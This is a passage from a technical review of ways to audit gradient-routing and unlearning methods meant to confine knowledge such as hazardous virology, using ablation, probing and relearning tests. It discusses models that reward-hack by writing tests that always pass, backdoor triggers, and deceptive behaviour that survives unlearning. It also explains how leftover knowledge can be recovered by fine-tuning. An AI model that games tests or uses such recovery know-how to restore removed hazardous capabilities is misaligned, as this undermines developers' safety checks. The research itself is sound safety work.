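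GRAFT's hack rate of zero is lower than confinement alone should produce. The filtered model learned no hacks from the recordings and still hacked on 30% of tasks, using what it already knew, so GRAFT must also have suppressed some of that existing behaviour. The forget adapter, with its double updates, may have made hacking too likely on unlabelled recordings, and the retain adapter may have learned to counteract it. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave the retain adapter's push against hacking unopposed.

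If that happened, the retained parameters could have learned new ways to hack that the model doesn't use. The study measures behaviour rather than leakage itself, so a low hack rate is consistent with both successful confinement and leaked knowledge that the model has learned not to use.

The evidence for absorption is also indirect, and Ward and colleagues call their own evidence weak. They point out that the forget adapter may simply make missed hacks likely enough that the retain adapter has little left to learn. They tested a fixed version of this idea by training the forget adapter on the labelled hacks, then freezing it before training the retain adapter. GRAFT did better, so it probably helps that the forget adapter keeps learning. But in unpublished exploratory tests on small tasks, they didn't find the strong separation between the two sets of gradients that Shilov and colleagues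 had reported.

### What a trained model already knows

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing a network needs to do something, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether it does so. Before GRAFT began, Qwen3-8B could already write a test that always passes. Deleting the forget adapter removes the habit of writing such tests, but the knowledge of how to write them remains in the frozen model.

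If a pretrained model already knows virology, an adapter can confine only what the model learns from further papers. Roland and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments only because they had filtered the frozen core's data before pretraining.

Freezing makes the audit simpler. In GRAFT, new knowledge can leak only into the retain adapter, because the rest of the retained parameters never change. The leak-free reference is then the same pretrained model after further training without the forget set, and producing it takes much less compute than training a new model.

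Unfreezing the model wouldn't move its old knowledge into the region. Suppose the retained unit fires at 0.5 and already has an output weight of 2. The output is 1, which matches the target, so the error is zero and the region's weight gets no gradient. To move the knowledge, a developer first has to make the retained parameters worse at the task.

### Moving old knowledge into new neurons

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with image classifiers that have learned from corrupted data. In one test, an attacker adds a small visual trigger to some training images and labels them all as the same class. The developer later discovers only some of these images.

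Retraining without the discovered images works badly. The classifier can relearn the attacker's rule from a few missed images, and it then applies that rule to every image with the trigger. Random labelling mistakes do less harm, because learning one wrong label doesn't affect other images.

REM adds new neurons to the trained classifier, then trains the original network away from the wrong labels on the discovered images until its accuracy on those labels drops below 20%. This also damages the network's other abilities, so REM trains the expanded network on the full dataset to repair them. During this training, all the discovered images activate the same random fifth of the new neurons, while every other image activates its own random fifth. The shared neurons take up the corruption, and an extra loss keeps pushing it out of the original network. Finally, REM discards the new neurons.

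When half of the triggered images had been discovered, the share of triggered images on which the original network followed the attacker's rule fell from 99% to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. With the new neurons on, the network still followed the rule. However, the undiscovered images had the same trigger as the discovered ones, so here too the region can learn the missed pattern from labelled examples.

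Across three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, REM restored the correct label on 81% of corrupted images. Retraining without the discovered images restored it on 54%, with the same accuracy on clean images. But a version of REM that removed the corruption and repaired the network without redirecting anything reached 77%, so the new neurons account for only a small part of the average gain.

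Their contribution may be small because the masks are random. On average, an undiscovered image switches on only about a fifth of the channel, which limits how much the channel can absorb from it. Schoepf and colleagues name the masks as REM's main limitation. An idealised version that was given the full set of corrupted images did somewhat better than REM itself.

REM took about 11% of the original training time, but it needs the whole training set. The removal step also trains the original network to avoid the attacker's answer, so chance-level accuracy could mean that the network still encodes the rule but has learned not to follow it.

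## The ablation test: removing the region and measuring what is left

The simplest way to test whether the designated region holds the forget knowledge is to delete the region and measure what the model can still do. A developer who plans to release the ablated model has to do this anyway. The result is hard to interpret because forget loss can rise if the knowledge was in the region, if the deletion damaged the model's general language ability, or if the knowledge is still in the model but nothing uses it any more.

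### The procedure

A complete test has five steps.

1. With the region on, measure the loss on forget text and on retain text that the model didn't see in training.
2. Set the region to zero and measure both losses again.
3. Train the remaining weights briefly on retain data to repair general damage, then measure both losses a third time.
4. Compare the results with those of a filtered-data model.
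5. Repeat the deletion and the repair on a control model that has the same added neurons but trained without routing.

The test text needs accurate labels even if the training text has poor ones. Cloud and colleagues withheld labels from ERA during training but kept every label on the validation stories correct. In the Wikipedia experiment, the same classifier labelled both the training and the test articles. If it consistently labels some kind of biology as medicine, the biology test set will lack that kind too, and the test will not measure the leakage those errors cause.

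The repair should be short and must not refill the region. For ERA, Cloud and colleagues trained on 64 retain stories and kept the weights from the step with the lowest loss on them, which usually came within the first two steps. Their larger virology model needed 32 steps, or about 4 million tokens of web text, and they blocked all gradients to the deleted units. Missing labels can also contaminate the repair. If half of the tree stories had been unlabelled, about 7 of ERA's 64 repair stories would have been about trees. SGTM and GRAM need no repair because they train the retained weights to work with the region off.

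### What the unrouted control rules out

Deleting neurons from a network might raise its loss regardless of what those neurons had learned. ERA's unrouted control rules this out for ERA, because the same deletion had a negligible effect on the control. Cloud and colleagues had also applied ERA's small penalty on activations to the control. The penalty made no measurable difference to the average forget loss before the deletion, which was 1.47 in both the control and an ordinary model.

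The control doesn't show that the region held knowledge of trees specifically. Without routing, the network's computation is spread across the 320 added neurons and thousands of others, so deleting the 320 does little harm. Routing concentrates learning in those neurons, which could make them important for every kind of story. A stricter control would route arbitrary words that are as common as the tree words but unrelated to trees. If deleting that region raised the loss on tree stories just as much, the rise in loss under ERA would be little evidence of where the knowledge of trees was.

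### When the deletion damages everything

The full figures for the 0.7-billion-parameter virology model show how misleading the forget loss can be on its own. Cloud and colleagues trained the 20-layer model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, and added about half of a set of hazardous-biology texts so that it saw some virology. The 20 tokens they routed to hidden units in the first eight layers ranged from "COVID" and "influenza" to more general words such as "cell", "gene" and "tumor".

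For these tokens, the mask weight on the other hidden units in those layers was −0.00000005, effectively zero. The retained units were therefore barely trained to suppress the routed words, unlike those in the small story model, where the weight was −0.75.

| Test text | Loss before deletion | Loss after deletion | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 1.687 |
| Hazardous biology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 1.638 |
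| Educational web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 1.939 |

These rises mean that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell to 19% of its earlier value on the biology text and to 14% on the web pages. Subtracting one rise from the other gives a rough measure of the effect specific to biology:

$$\Delta L_{\text{forget}} - \Delta L_{\text{retain}} = 1.687 - 1.939 = -0.252.$$

The difference turned positive, at +0.15, only after the repair and a little retraining on biology, which belongs to the relearning test.

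Cloud and colleagues report no losses between the repair and the retraining, so the effect of the repair alone is unknown. The biology gap was probably wider at that point, because training on biology texts should narrow it. But the repair may have created part of the gap. It used the same kind of web pages as the retain test, so it would reduce loss more on those pages than on biology even if the deletion had damaged both equally. Applying the same deletion and repair to an unrouted model of this size would show how large that bias is.

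Leaving the routed tokens out of the loss tests whether the model has only stopped predicting words like "virus". The rise in loss barely changes without them, but this means little just after the deletion, when the model is bad at predicting everything. The test is more useful at the end of the experiment, when the remaining rise is 0.17 without the routed tokens and 0.18 with them. The region had therefore affected the model's predictions of biology text well beyond the 20 words.

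General damage also depends on which parts of the network make up the region. Cloud and colleagues tried routing to attention heads and found that deleting them badly hurt performance on retain data. This was one of their reasons for using MLP neurons.

### Correcting for words that became impossible

Loss has no upper limit, so a few very small probabilities can dominate it. If an ablated model gives a Spanish word a probability of one in a million wherever it appears, each occurrence has a loss of 13.8 nats. A single adjustment to the word's score might remove much of that loss without teaching the model any grammar.

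The token-by-token corrections that Shilov and colleagues fit after ablation make this adjustment. They call the step logit calibration. (A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.) For the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, they choose the corrections that minimise

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}.$$

The weight of 100 prevents the calibration from improving the forget loss at the expense of the retain loss. Its effect is easiest to see for a word $v$ that never occurs in the retain set. Setting the derivative of $\ell$ to zero gives

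$$\bar p_{\text{forget}}(v) + 100\,\bar p_{\text{retain}}(v) = f_{\text{forget}}(v),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability that the calibrated model gives the word in each kind of text and $f_{\text{forget}}$ is the word's actual frequency in the forget text.

Suppose a word makes up 1% of Spanish text, but the model gives it a probability of only one in a million in that text. If the model gives it one in a billion in English text, calibration raises its probability in Spanish to 0.9%, and the loss on the word falls from 13.8 to 4.7. If the model gives it one in a million in both languages, calibration raises its probability only to 0.01%, and the loss falls only to 9.2, because raising the word's score further would increase the loss on English text too much. Calibration can therefore correct a word's overall frequency only to the extent that the model already gives the word a higher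 probability in the texts where it belongs.

Shilov and colleagues calibrate every model with full access to both datasets, including the filtered models that had not been trained on any forget data. This makes the comparison fair, but the calibrated loss is then measured on a model that has had a little training on forget data. A developer who wants to know how the released model will behave also needs the uncalibrated loss.

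### Which words got worse

An average rise of 0.2 in loss could mean that every token has become slightly harder to predict, or that the loss has risen by 20 on 1% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Shilov and colleagues checked which was closer to the truth for SGTM by looking at the calibrated loss on every token in the biology test set. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, and no large group of extreme values. Its high average loss on biology therefore doesn't depend on a few tokens with extreme losses.

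The distribution doesn't show which words had higher loss after the ablation. Moderate increases on technical terms would suggest that the model lost knowledge of biology, while the same increases on words like "the" and "which" would suggest that it became weaker in general.

Roland and colleagues took one short sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and coloured each word by how much higher its loss was than in an ordinary model. The strongest colour marked an increase comparable to the 90th percentile for a model trained without the domain. With GRAM's module off, the large increases were on specialised words such as "latency", "viral", "misclassify" and "scission", while the loss on function words and general vocabulary hardly changed. With the module on, these increases almost disappeared.

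The increases were sparse in GRAM and broad in SGTM, but both results can be true, because a few specialised words per sentence add up to many over 5,000 articles. SGTM's broader shift may also include some general weakness.

Roland and colleagues chose the GRAM example sentences only as illustrations. They found the same pattern with MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on forget text. Fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, so much of the knowledge must have survived. A loss increase on the right words is therefore evidence that the effect is specific to the subject, but the increase could equally well come from suppressing the knowledge as from removing it.

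### Reading SGTM's 99%

SGTM's compute penalty on biology after ablation is 99%, against 95% and 96% for the two filters, but the SGTM figure is less precise than it looks. Shilov and colleagues convert losses into compute using a curve of the form $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is training compute, fitted to four ordinary models. The smallest of these used about 1.8% of the compute of the largest. The filtered models' losses correspond to 5% and 4% of the largest model's compute, which is within the fitted range, but SGTM's corresponds to 1%, which requires extrapolating the curve beyond any model they trained. SGTM's biology loss is certainly higher than the filtered models' losses, but the data don't establish that its compute ratio is a fifth of the weak filter's.

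A score below the filtered models' also needs an explanation, since perfect confinement should only match a model that never saw the forget set. General damage to the model is one possible explanation. Shilov and colleagues report a small compute penalty on general knowledge for SGTM, given as 5% in some places and 6% in others. But SGTM still has higher biology loss than the filtered models when checkpoints are matched for loss on general knowledge, so damage that shows up on general text can't explain the result.

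If the cause is that the region absorbed biology from the medical and chemical articles, as Shilov and colleagues believe, SGTM has a real advantage over filtering. But the retained weights might also have come to rely on the region for biology in particular, and would then do badly without it even if they contained some biology themselves.

### Turning a module up gradually

Deleting a region compares only two states of the model. The test in which Roland and colleagues gradually scaled up a GRAM module also covers the states in between. With the other modules off, each layer computes

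$$h_{\text{out}}(x) = \text{core}(x) + t\cdot\text{aux}(x), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

For each of the four modules in the 800-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on the module's own subject rose steadily with $t$, reaching 0.98 for virology, while the ratio on core text stayed flat.

This adds to the ablation test by making general damage an unlikely explanation. If the virology module had been supplying ordinary language skills, core performance would have risen along with virology. The capability also does not depend on the exact strength of the module's output, even though training used the module only fully on or fully off.

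However, the curve can't show where the knowledge is stored. If the core knew virology and the module only supplied a signal that brought this knowledge into use, turning up the signal would produce the same smooth rise. Roland and colleagues ran the same test on low-rank adapters attached to a frozen core that had trained without the virology data, and the ratio again rose smoothly, to 0.95. In that model, the adapter must have held most of what the virology papers taught. GRAM's similar curve is what successful confinement should produce, but it doesn't establish that confinement succeeded.

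### Knowledge that nothing uses

Suppose a retained unit in an early layer encodes the answer to a question about viruses, and writes a signal of 1 into the residual stream whenever the question comes up. A unit in the designated region reads this signal and adds 5 to the score of the correct word. Deleting the region removes the 5, and the loss rises as if the answer were gone from the whole model. But the early unit still encodes the answer, and a small change to one later weight could make the model produce it again.

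Both units can learn their parts from an unlabelled virology paper. In GRAM, they can also learn them from a labelled paper that updates the core. Even without either kind of paper, the early unit might learn a similar signal from ordinary biology.

The stories Cloud and colleagues sampled from their models suggest that something like this happened in ERA. They gave each model an opening sentence about a big oak tree and printed the first two continuations. The model trained only on the retain set wrote fluent stories that had nothing to do with trees. In one, the oak tree became a character called Bob who went shopping for thread.

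The ablated ERA model produced broken sentences about the right subject. One continuation had birds flying around, and the other included the words "The squirrels sat squirrels on the branch". Neither of the retain-only model's continuations mentioned birds, squirrels or branches. Two samples per model are very few, but they suggest that ERA's retained weights still linked oak trees to the things found in them. If so, the high forget loss comes partly from damaged grammar and overstates how much knowledge about trees the ablation removed.

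GRAM's samples look more like those of a filtered model. Roland and colleagues prompted the models with a story opening in which a boy wakes up to a strange whirring noise outside his home. With the module for stories about aliens on, GRAM continued with a small alien in the yard. With it off, the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a little robot. Both robot stories were coherent. Reading samples can't replace measurement, especially with one continuation per setting, but it is a quick way to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or is damaged.

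### When the rest of the network compensates

The ablation test also assumes that the rest of the network works as before once the region is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that this assumption often fails in ordinary language models. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

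The direct effect of a layer is how much its output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The ablation effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced by its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were only weakly related. This is unexpected, because losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, making the ablation effect at least as large as the direct effect.

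This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, removing an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more to the correct answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers normally reduce support for the preferred answer, and they reduced it less after the removal. The compensation was partial, and it appeared even though training had never randomly switched off parts of the model, which is the obvious way to teach a network to cope with missing parts.

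*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended these results from factual prompts to the full range of training text. Removing a single attention head was enough to trigger self-repair, but the repair was imperfect and noisy. The study traced the weaker downward push to a small set of neurons in the MLP layers.

Self-repair makes a deleted layer look less important than it was, which complicates attempts to work out what the layer does. Its effect on a confinement test depends on how the repair happens. If a later retained layer starts to supply the correct answer after the deletion, the released model has the knowledge, and the low forget loss correctly indicates leakage.

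Deleting the region can also weaken a later layer's downward push on the correct word's score. Suppose that the region adds 3 to the score and a later layer normally subtracts 1 in response. Deleting the region removes both effects, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The difference of 1 isn't leaked knowledge, because the later layer only reacts to the strength of the answer and needn't store anything about viruses. The filtered-data model is therefore a better guide to how far performance should fall than the size of the region's contribution before the deletion.

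Self-repair is also a reason to delete the whole region at once. SGTM's region, for example, has units in every block. If an auditor removed the units from one block at a time, the units in later blocks might compensate, and each block's units would look unimportant even if the region as a whole held nearly all of the biology knowledge.

The replacement method of McGrath and colleagues could also help diagnose general damage. Setting a region to zero removes both the information it carries about a particular text and any steady signal that later layers depend on. Substituting the region's output on other ordinary text removes most of the information but keeps the steady signal. If the virology model's loss on web pages rose by 1.939 with the region at zero but hardly at all with this replacement, the damage would come mainly from the missing signal. The released model would still need a repair,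 but the developer would know that removing the region had removed little ordinary knowledge.

An auditor can look for a backup directly by measuring how much each retained layer raises or lowers the correct word's score on forget text, before and after the deletion. If a layer lowered the score before the deletion and lowers it less afterward, it may only be reacting to the region's absence. A layer that starts to raise the score is a better place to look for leaked knowledge.

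## The probing test: reading routed knowledge from the remaining activations

After ablation, a model can perform badly on virology even though its retained weights still compute the right answer, because that answer does not reach the output. A probe may be able to find it. A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as a virus's family, from a network's activations. The network stays frozen while the probe trains.

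Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a simple reason why the output can miss this information. Suppose there are only two candidates for the next token, with scores of 2 and 1, so the first has a probability of 73%. If the activations shift in a direction that adds 3 to every score, the scores become 5 and 4, and the probability is still 73%. The activations could carry the answer to a question along that direction without affecting what the model writes. (The paper's formal theorem also assumes random variation in the activations that is independent of the prompt. A deterministic network has no such variation, but the basic argument doesn't need it.)

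### The procedure

A probing test for leakage has five steps.

1. Delete the designated region and freeze the retained parameters.
2. Choose a question about the forget set whose answer isn't in the prompt, and record the activations of each layer on prompts that pose it.
3. Train one probe per layer, choose the best layer on a second set of examples, and measure that probe's accuracy on a third.
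4. Repeat the test on a filtered-data model and on an ordinary model that trained on everything.
5. Repeat it with scrambled labels, to see how much the probe can learn by itself.

If the designated region is still on, the probe may be reading what that region has written into the residual stream. What the probe is trained to predict matters just as much. Detecting whether a text is about viruses is not evidence of leakage, because the words are in the prompt and any model can carry them forward in its activations.

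*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a model's behaviour, uses a question format that suits this test. Each question has one correct and one incorrect answer, and a linear probe is trained on the last token's activations to tell them apart. Where possible, the incorrect answers come from the model's own mistakes. An auditor comparing several models should use the same incorrect answers for all of them, since a weaker model's mistakes may be less plausible and therefore easier to spot.

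*LUMOS* also chooses the layer on a development set and reports scores on a separate test set. Using one set for both would inflate the reported score. Suppose a model has 16 layers, every probe has a true accuracy of 76%, and the test has 1,000 questions. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 16 would score about 78.4% on average, by chance.

### Placing the score between two references

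Suppose that the probe is right 78% of the time on the ablated model, 76% on the filtered-data model and 93% on the ordinary model. (These numbers are invented.) The ablated model's share of the gap between the references is

$$\frac{78-76}{93-76} = \frac{2}{17} \approx 12\%.$$

If chance is 50%, the ablated model keeps 28 of the ordinary model's 43 percentage points above chance, or 65%. This makes it look much worse than a comparison with the filtered reference does, but most of those 28 points come from knowledge the model learned from the retain set.

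The 12% is also uncertain. With 1,000 independent test questions for each model, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the share could be from about −10% to 33%. With 10,000 questions, the range narrows to between 5% and 19%. These ranges leave out the variation between training runs, which an auditor can measure only by training each model more than once. The share also describes probe accuracy, not the percentage of virology facts that escaped.

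### Handwritten digits and their certificates

The autoencoder experiment by Cloud and colleagues is the most thorough probing of a routed network. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top half of the autoencoder's 32-number code and the digits 5 to 9 to the bottom half. The probes are decoders, called certificates, which are each trained to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the code. This training doesn't change the encoder.

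The certificate for the bottom half had an average error of 0.32 on the digits 0 to 4 and 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9. Its failure on 0 to 4 is more convincing than a linear probe's would be, because the certificate has three layers and about 2.7 million weights, so it could have used information in more complicated forms.

However, a low error on the digits 0 to 4 wouldn't have proved a leak, since the certificate reached an error of 0.08 on them even with the unrouted encoder, which had never trained on those digits. An auditor without that comparison could easily mistake shared features for a failure of the mask.

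To get the split in the routed model, Cloud and colleagues needed two penalties as well as routing. One pushes the code towards zero, and the other discourages correlation between its halves. The table gives the certificate's error on digits 0 to 4, then on digits 5 to 9. All four encoders were trained on all ten digits, and the routed ones used a separate main decoder for each group of digits.

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
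|---|---|---|
| Without routing | 0.08 and 0.09 | 0.13 and 0.13 |
| With routing | 0.09 and 0.08 | 0.33 and 0.07 |

Neither routing nor the penalties produced a split alone. When the routed encoder processes a 3, the mask keeps the reconstruction error from training the bottom half of the code. Without penalties, training then neither encourages nor discourages storing the 3 there, and features learned from other digits still describe it. The penalties are unmasked and apply to every image, so with them the encoder learns to give a 3 a code near zero in the bottom half.

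The error of 0.32 therefore comes partly from training on 3s. The closest thing to a filtered reference for the routed model is the penalised encoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9, although its penalty was only a third as strong. Its error was 0.27.

The certificate also tests just one layer. Both halves of the code come from the same 512 hidden units, and the main decoder can rebuild a 3 from the full code, so those units must contain the information needed to rebuild it. A probe on those units should succeed even where the certificate fails. Similarly, a clean result at the last layer of a language model would not show what the middle layers contain.

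Removing only the correlation penalty changed the errors to 0.28 and 0.11, so that penalty helps but isn't essential. In another version, the researchers let the digits 0 to 4 train both halves and made the penalty on the bottom half much stronger, which gave errors of 0.23 and 0.13. More information about these digits got into the bottom half than under full routing, but a partial split remained.

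The third version used routing with one shared decoder and no penalties. The error was 0.32 for both groups of digits, so the certificate could read neither. Checking only the digits 0 to 4 would have suggested a perfect result. A probing test therefore needs a second probe for knowledge that should still be there.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that this clean split depends on the set-up. Under many other settings, the certificate still did worse on 0 to 4, but the difference was less striking. They consider separating digits unnatural because a network would benefit from sharing features between them.

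### Photographs and the residual connection

They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used a 34-layer residual network, routed 50 classes to each half of its final channels, and trained certificates to classify all 100 classes from one half. The split was again clear, but the network's overall accuracy fell significantly.

In brief additional tests, Cloud and colleagues found that routing caused both the split and the loss of accuracy, and that the penalty only made the split sharper. In the digit experiment, by contrast, routing without penalties produced no split. The difference may be because a classifier can discard whatever doesn't help it tell its classes apart, while an autoencoder has to preserve every stroke. The comparison network was trained on all 100 classes, so the experiment doesn't show how well a certificate would do on 50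 classes the network had never seen.

Splitting a middle layer also worked, but only after the researchers added a convolutional layer at the start of each decoder to break the residual connection. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a channel in the split layer continues into later blocks. The features in that layer then have to be directly usable by the later blocks as well as separated according to the split, which is probably why the extra layer helped.

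A transformer's residual stream is a connection of the same kind, and no part of it is reserved for a designated region made of heads and hidden units. An auditor therefore can't probe only a retained half, as Cloud and colleagues did with the code, and has to delete the region first and then probe the whole stream.

### What the California dimension leaves open

Cloud and colleagues gave the word "California" its own dimension of the residual stream. When "California" was the next word to predict, their mask blocked gradients through every other dimension in layers 6 to 18.

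To check the result, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each word's output vector pointed along the chosen dimension, and "California" came first. They also subtracted 30 from that dimension after layer 10 while the model was generating text. Four of the five samples then mentioned California, and the fifth was about the nervous system.

Both checks test only what the chosen dimension contains, so neither can show that the other dimensions contain no information about California. The word's output vector could have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the dimension and still rank highest in the vocabulary. The part of the vector in the other dimensions would then be 87% as long as the whole vector. Changing the dimension's value shows that the dimension can make the model write about California, but the model might be able to do so without it.

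The model probably also holds knowledge of California outside the chosen dimension. Only layers 6 to 18 had a mask, and it applied only when "California" was the word to predict. When the model learns to write "Sacramento" after "the capital of California is", no mask applies, so the gradient can reach every dimension. An auditor could test for this knowledge by setting the chosen dimension to zero and training a probe on the remaining dimensions to predict whether the next word is "California". Cloud and colleagues report no such test.

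### Probes of unlearned language models

No published study seems to have probed a language model trained with gradient routing. Shilov and colleagues test SGTM mainly with loss, gradient sizes and fine-tuning, and Roland and colleagues test GRAM mainly with loss and fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from models that learned the forget data through ordinary training and then underwent unlearning. Those models are more likely to contain hidden knowledge, because ordinary training spread it through the network.

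Reisizadeh and colleagues probed unlearned models with a decoder that generates whole answers. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's final scoring matrix to produce answers from that layer's activations. They used 80% of the questions about the material to be forgotten for training and the other 20% for testing. One question was about the year of a stag party mentioned in the news. The unlearned model answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks and several unlearning methods, the decoders recovered substantial information that the models were meant to forget and that didn't appear in their own outputs.

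RMU had held up well against earlier linear probes that chose between fixed answers, but the decoders recovered a lot of hazardous biology from it. A failed probe therefore rules out only information in a form that the probe could have read.

These results are harder to interpret as evidence of retained knowledge, because some of the recovered information may come from the decoder's own training. The decoders are large; the one for LLaMA2-7B has about 131 million weights, and for the news questions it trained on about 80 examples. Another benchmark has 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors, so unless the training and test questions cover different authors, nearly every test question is about an author the decoder has trained on. The comparison includes only the original and unlearned models, with none retrained without the forget set. Repeating the test on a model never trained on text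 about these authors would show how much of the information comes from the decoder.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes a retrained reference, though for image classifiers. The study froze each network and trained a new final layer on all the original classes. Several unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, yet the new layer still recognised that class well. The retrained network is needed to tell how much of this recognition comes from features shared with the other classes.

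High probe accuracy can be weak evidence that unlearning failed. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used probes to distinguish two contrasting contexts for the same test item. The probes were 99% accurate on the original model and 93% to 99% accurate after unlearning. But the contexts differed in the prompt itself, so a model could represent the difference perfectly even if it no longer behaved deceptively.

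In one of the two models, the average position of the first context along the original model's separating direction also moved from +176 to −171 at layer 56. A probe trained on the original model could therefore give the opposite answer on the unlearned one, so each model needs a newly trained probe.

The study also used a probe to predict from the activations which items the original model would give in on. The probe was barely better than chance, so the researchers didn't use it to judge whether the tendency to give in had survived unlearning. Likewise, a probe's failure to find virology knowledge in a routed model after ablation is evidence of confinement only if the probe can find that knowledge in the ordinary model.

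### Probes that learn the answers themselves

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for memorisation by the probe. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

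Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large probe scores 78% on the real task and 70% on the control, while a small probe scores 75% and 52%. The small probe is the better choice because its selectivity is 23 points, compared with 8 for the large one.

For virology, the control would assign each virus a random family and use that label for every sentence that mentions the virus. Shuffling the labels separately for each sentence is a weaker check because it leaves no consistent pairing to memorise, so even a very large probe falls to chance on new sentences. The auditor can do better still by keeping some viruses out of the probe's training data and testing only on those.

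The filtered-data reference corrects for some memorisation, because the same probe can memorise about as much from either model. But memorisation raises all the scores, and if they all approach 100%, a real difference between the models becomes hard to see.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by never training the probe on the removed knowledge. Its models learned an artificial grammar, in which several rules can expand the same symbol, and were then fine-tuned on data that used only some of the rules. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify a symbol from examples that used the kept rules, then tested it on sequences where a deleted rule had produced the symbol. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones.

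An auditor could adapt this to virology by training a probe to tell correct from incorrect answers in geography and chemistry, then testing it on virology. A high score couldn't come from virology the probe had learned, but the auditor would still need the filtered-data model to show how much ordinary biology contributes. A low score would be ambiguous, because the retained parameters might represent virology in a different form from geography and chemistry.

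### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Only the comparison with a model trained on filtered data gives evidence about whether the information came from the forget set.

In ERA, the retained neurons may be using information about where "tree" belongs to suppress the word there. A probe on the retained activations could distinguish this from the neurons lacking that information if it predicted where "tree" comes next more accurately than a probe on a model trained only on the retain set.

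The auditor could then remove the information from the activations and check the model's output. If "tree" became more likely in the right places, the model had been using the information to suppress the word. If it became less likely, the model had been using the information to predict the word. If nothing changed, the model was apparently not using the information.

The usual way to remove it is to erase the direction that the probe reads. For an activation vector $h$ and a probe direction $w$ of length 1, the edited vector is

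$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

Erasing the probe's direction from the activations often leaves some of the information behind. Suppose that two activations both average +1 when "tree" comes next and −1 when it doesn't, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first and 2 in the second. If both cases are equally common, the best linear probe is right 87% of the time, and it gives the first activation four times as much weight as the second. After the auditor erases the probe's direction, the old probe's accuracy drops to 50%, but a new probe trained on the edited activations is still right about 65% of the time. The rest of the network could also be using the information that remains, so an unchanged output after the erasure wouldn't prove that the information was unused.

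*Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe after every erasure, before drawing conclusions from the model's behaviour. In the models studied, when the researchers erased a whole subspace rather than one direction, no linear probe they could fit recovered the information. Measured this way, the information mattered to the models' performance.

A larger erasure is also more likely to damage something else. An auditor should erase a random subspace of the same size for comparison, and check that the loss on retain text stays about the same. If no new probe can find the information and the prediction of "tree" still doesn't change, the released model probably isn't using the information, though a little fine-tuning might connect it to the output again.

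## The relearning test: how fast the removed knowledge returns

An auditor can also look for leftover knowledge by fine-tuning the ablated model on some forget data and measuring how fast its forget loss falls. If the retained parameters still encode most of virology, a few small changes may restore the ability. A model trained on filtered data should take longer because it has to learn the subject for the first time. Unlike probing, this test doesn't require the auditor to guess which layer holds the knowledge or in what form, because gradient descent finds it. Someone who downloaded the model and wanted to restore its knowledge of virology would probably try the same thing.

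### Why leftover knowledge comes back faster

Take a network with only two weights in a row. The early weight $u$ turns a question into a signal and the later weight $v$ turns the signal into an answer, so the output is $y = uv$. The correct output is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (uv-1)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (uv-1)\,u.$$

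During training, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight's value. We compare two models, both trained with a learning rate of 0.1. In the first, the early weight still encodes the answer but has no effect on the output ($u = 1$, $v = 0$). The second has learned nothing and starts with small weights ($u = v = 0.1$).

| | Output before fine-tuning | Output after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
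| Early weight intact | 0 | 0.76 |
| Nothing learned | 0.01 | 0.06 |

An ablation test would show the first model with slightly less of the targeted knowledge, but ten steps of fine-tuning show that it had retained most of it.

The second model gets to the same point after about 29 steps. The evidence of leakage is that a model relearns virology faster than one that never saw the forget set. Recovery alone is not evidence, because any model will learn virology with enough training on it.

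### Setting up the test

The published tests on routed models differ in almost every respect.

| Model | Forget data | Length of fine-tuning | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, small story model | 64 stories | 40 steps | Lowest forget loss reached |
| Virology model, 0.7 billion parameters | 2 texts | 20 steps | Lowest forget loss reached |
| SGTM, Wikipedia | 260,000 biology tokens per step | Until the loss matches an ordinary model's | Number of steps |
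| GRAM, children's stories | 128 sequences per topic | 75 steps | Compute ratio afterwards |
| GRAM, web text and papers | 512 sequences per domain | Up to 200 passes | Best compute ratio reached |

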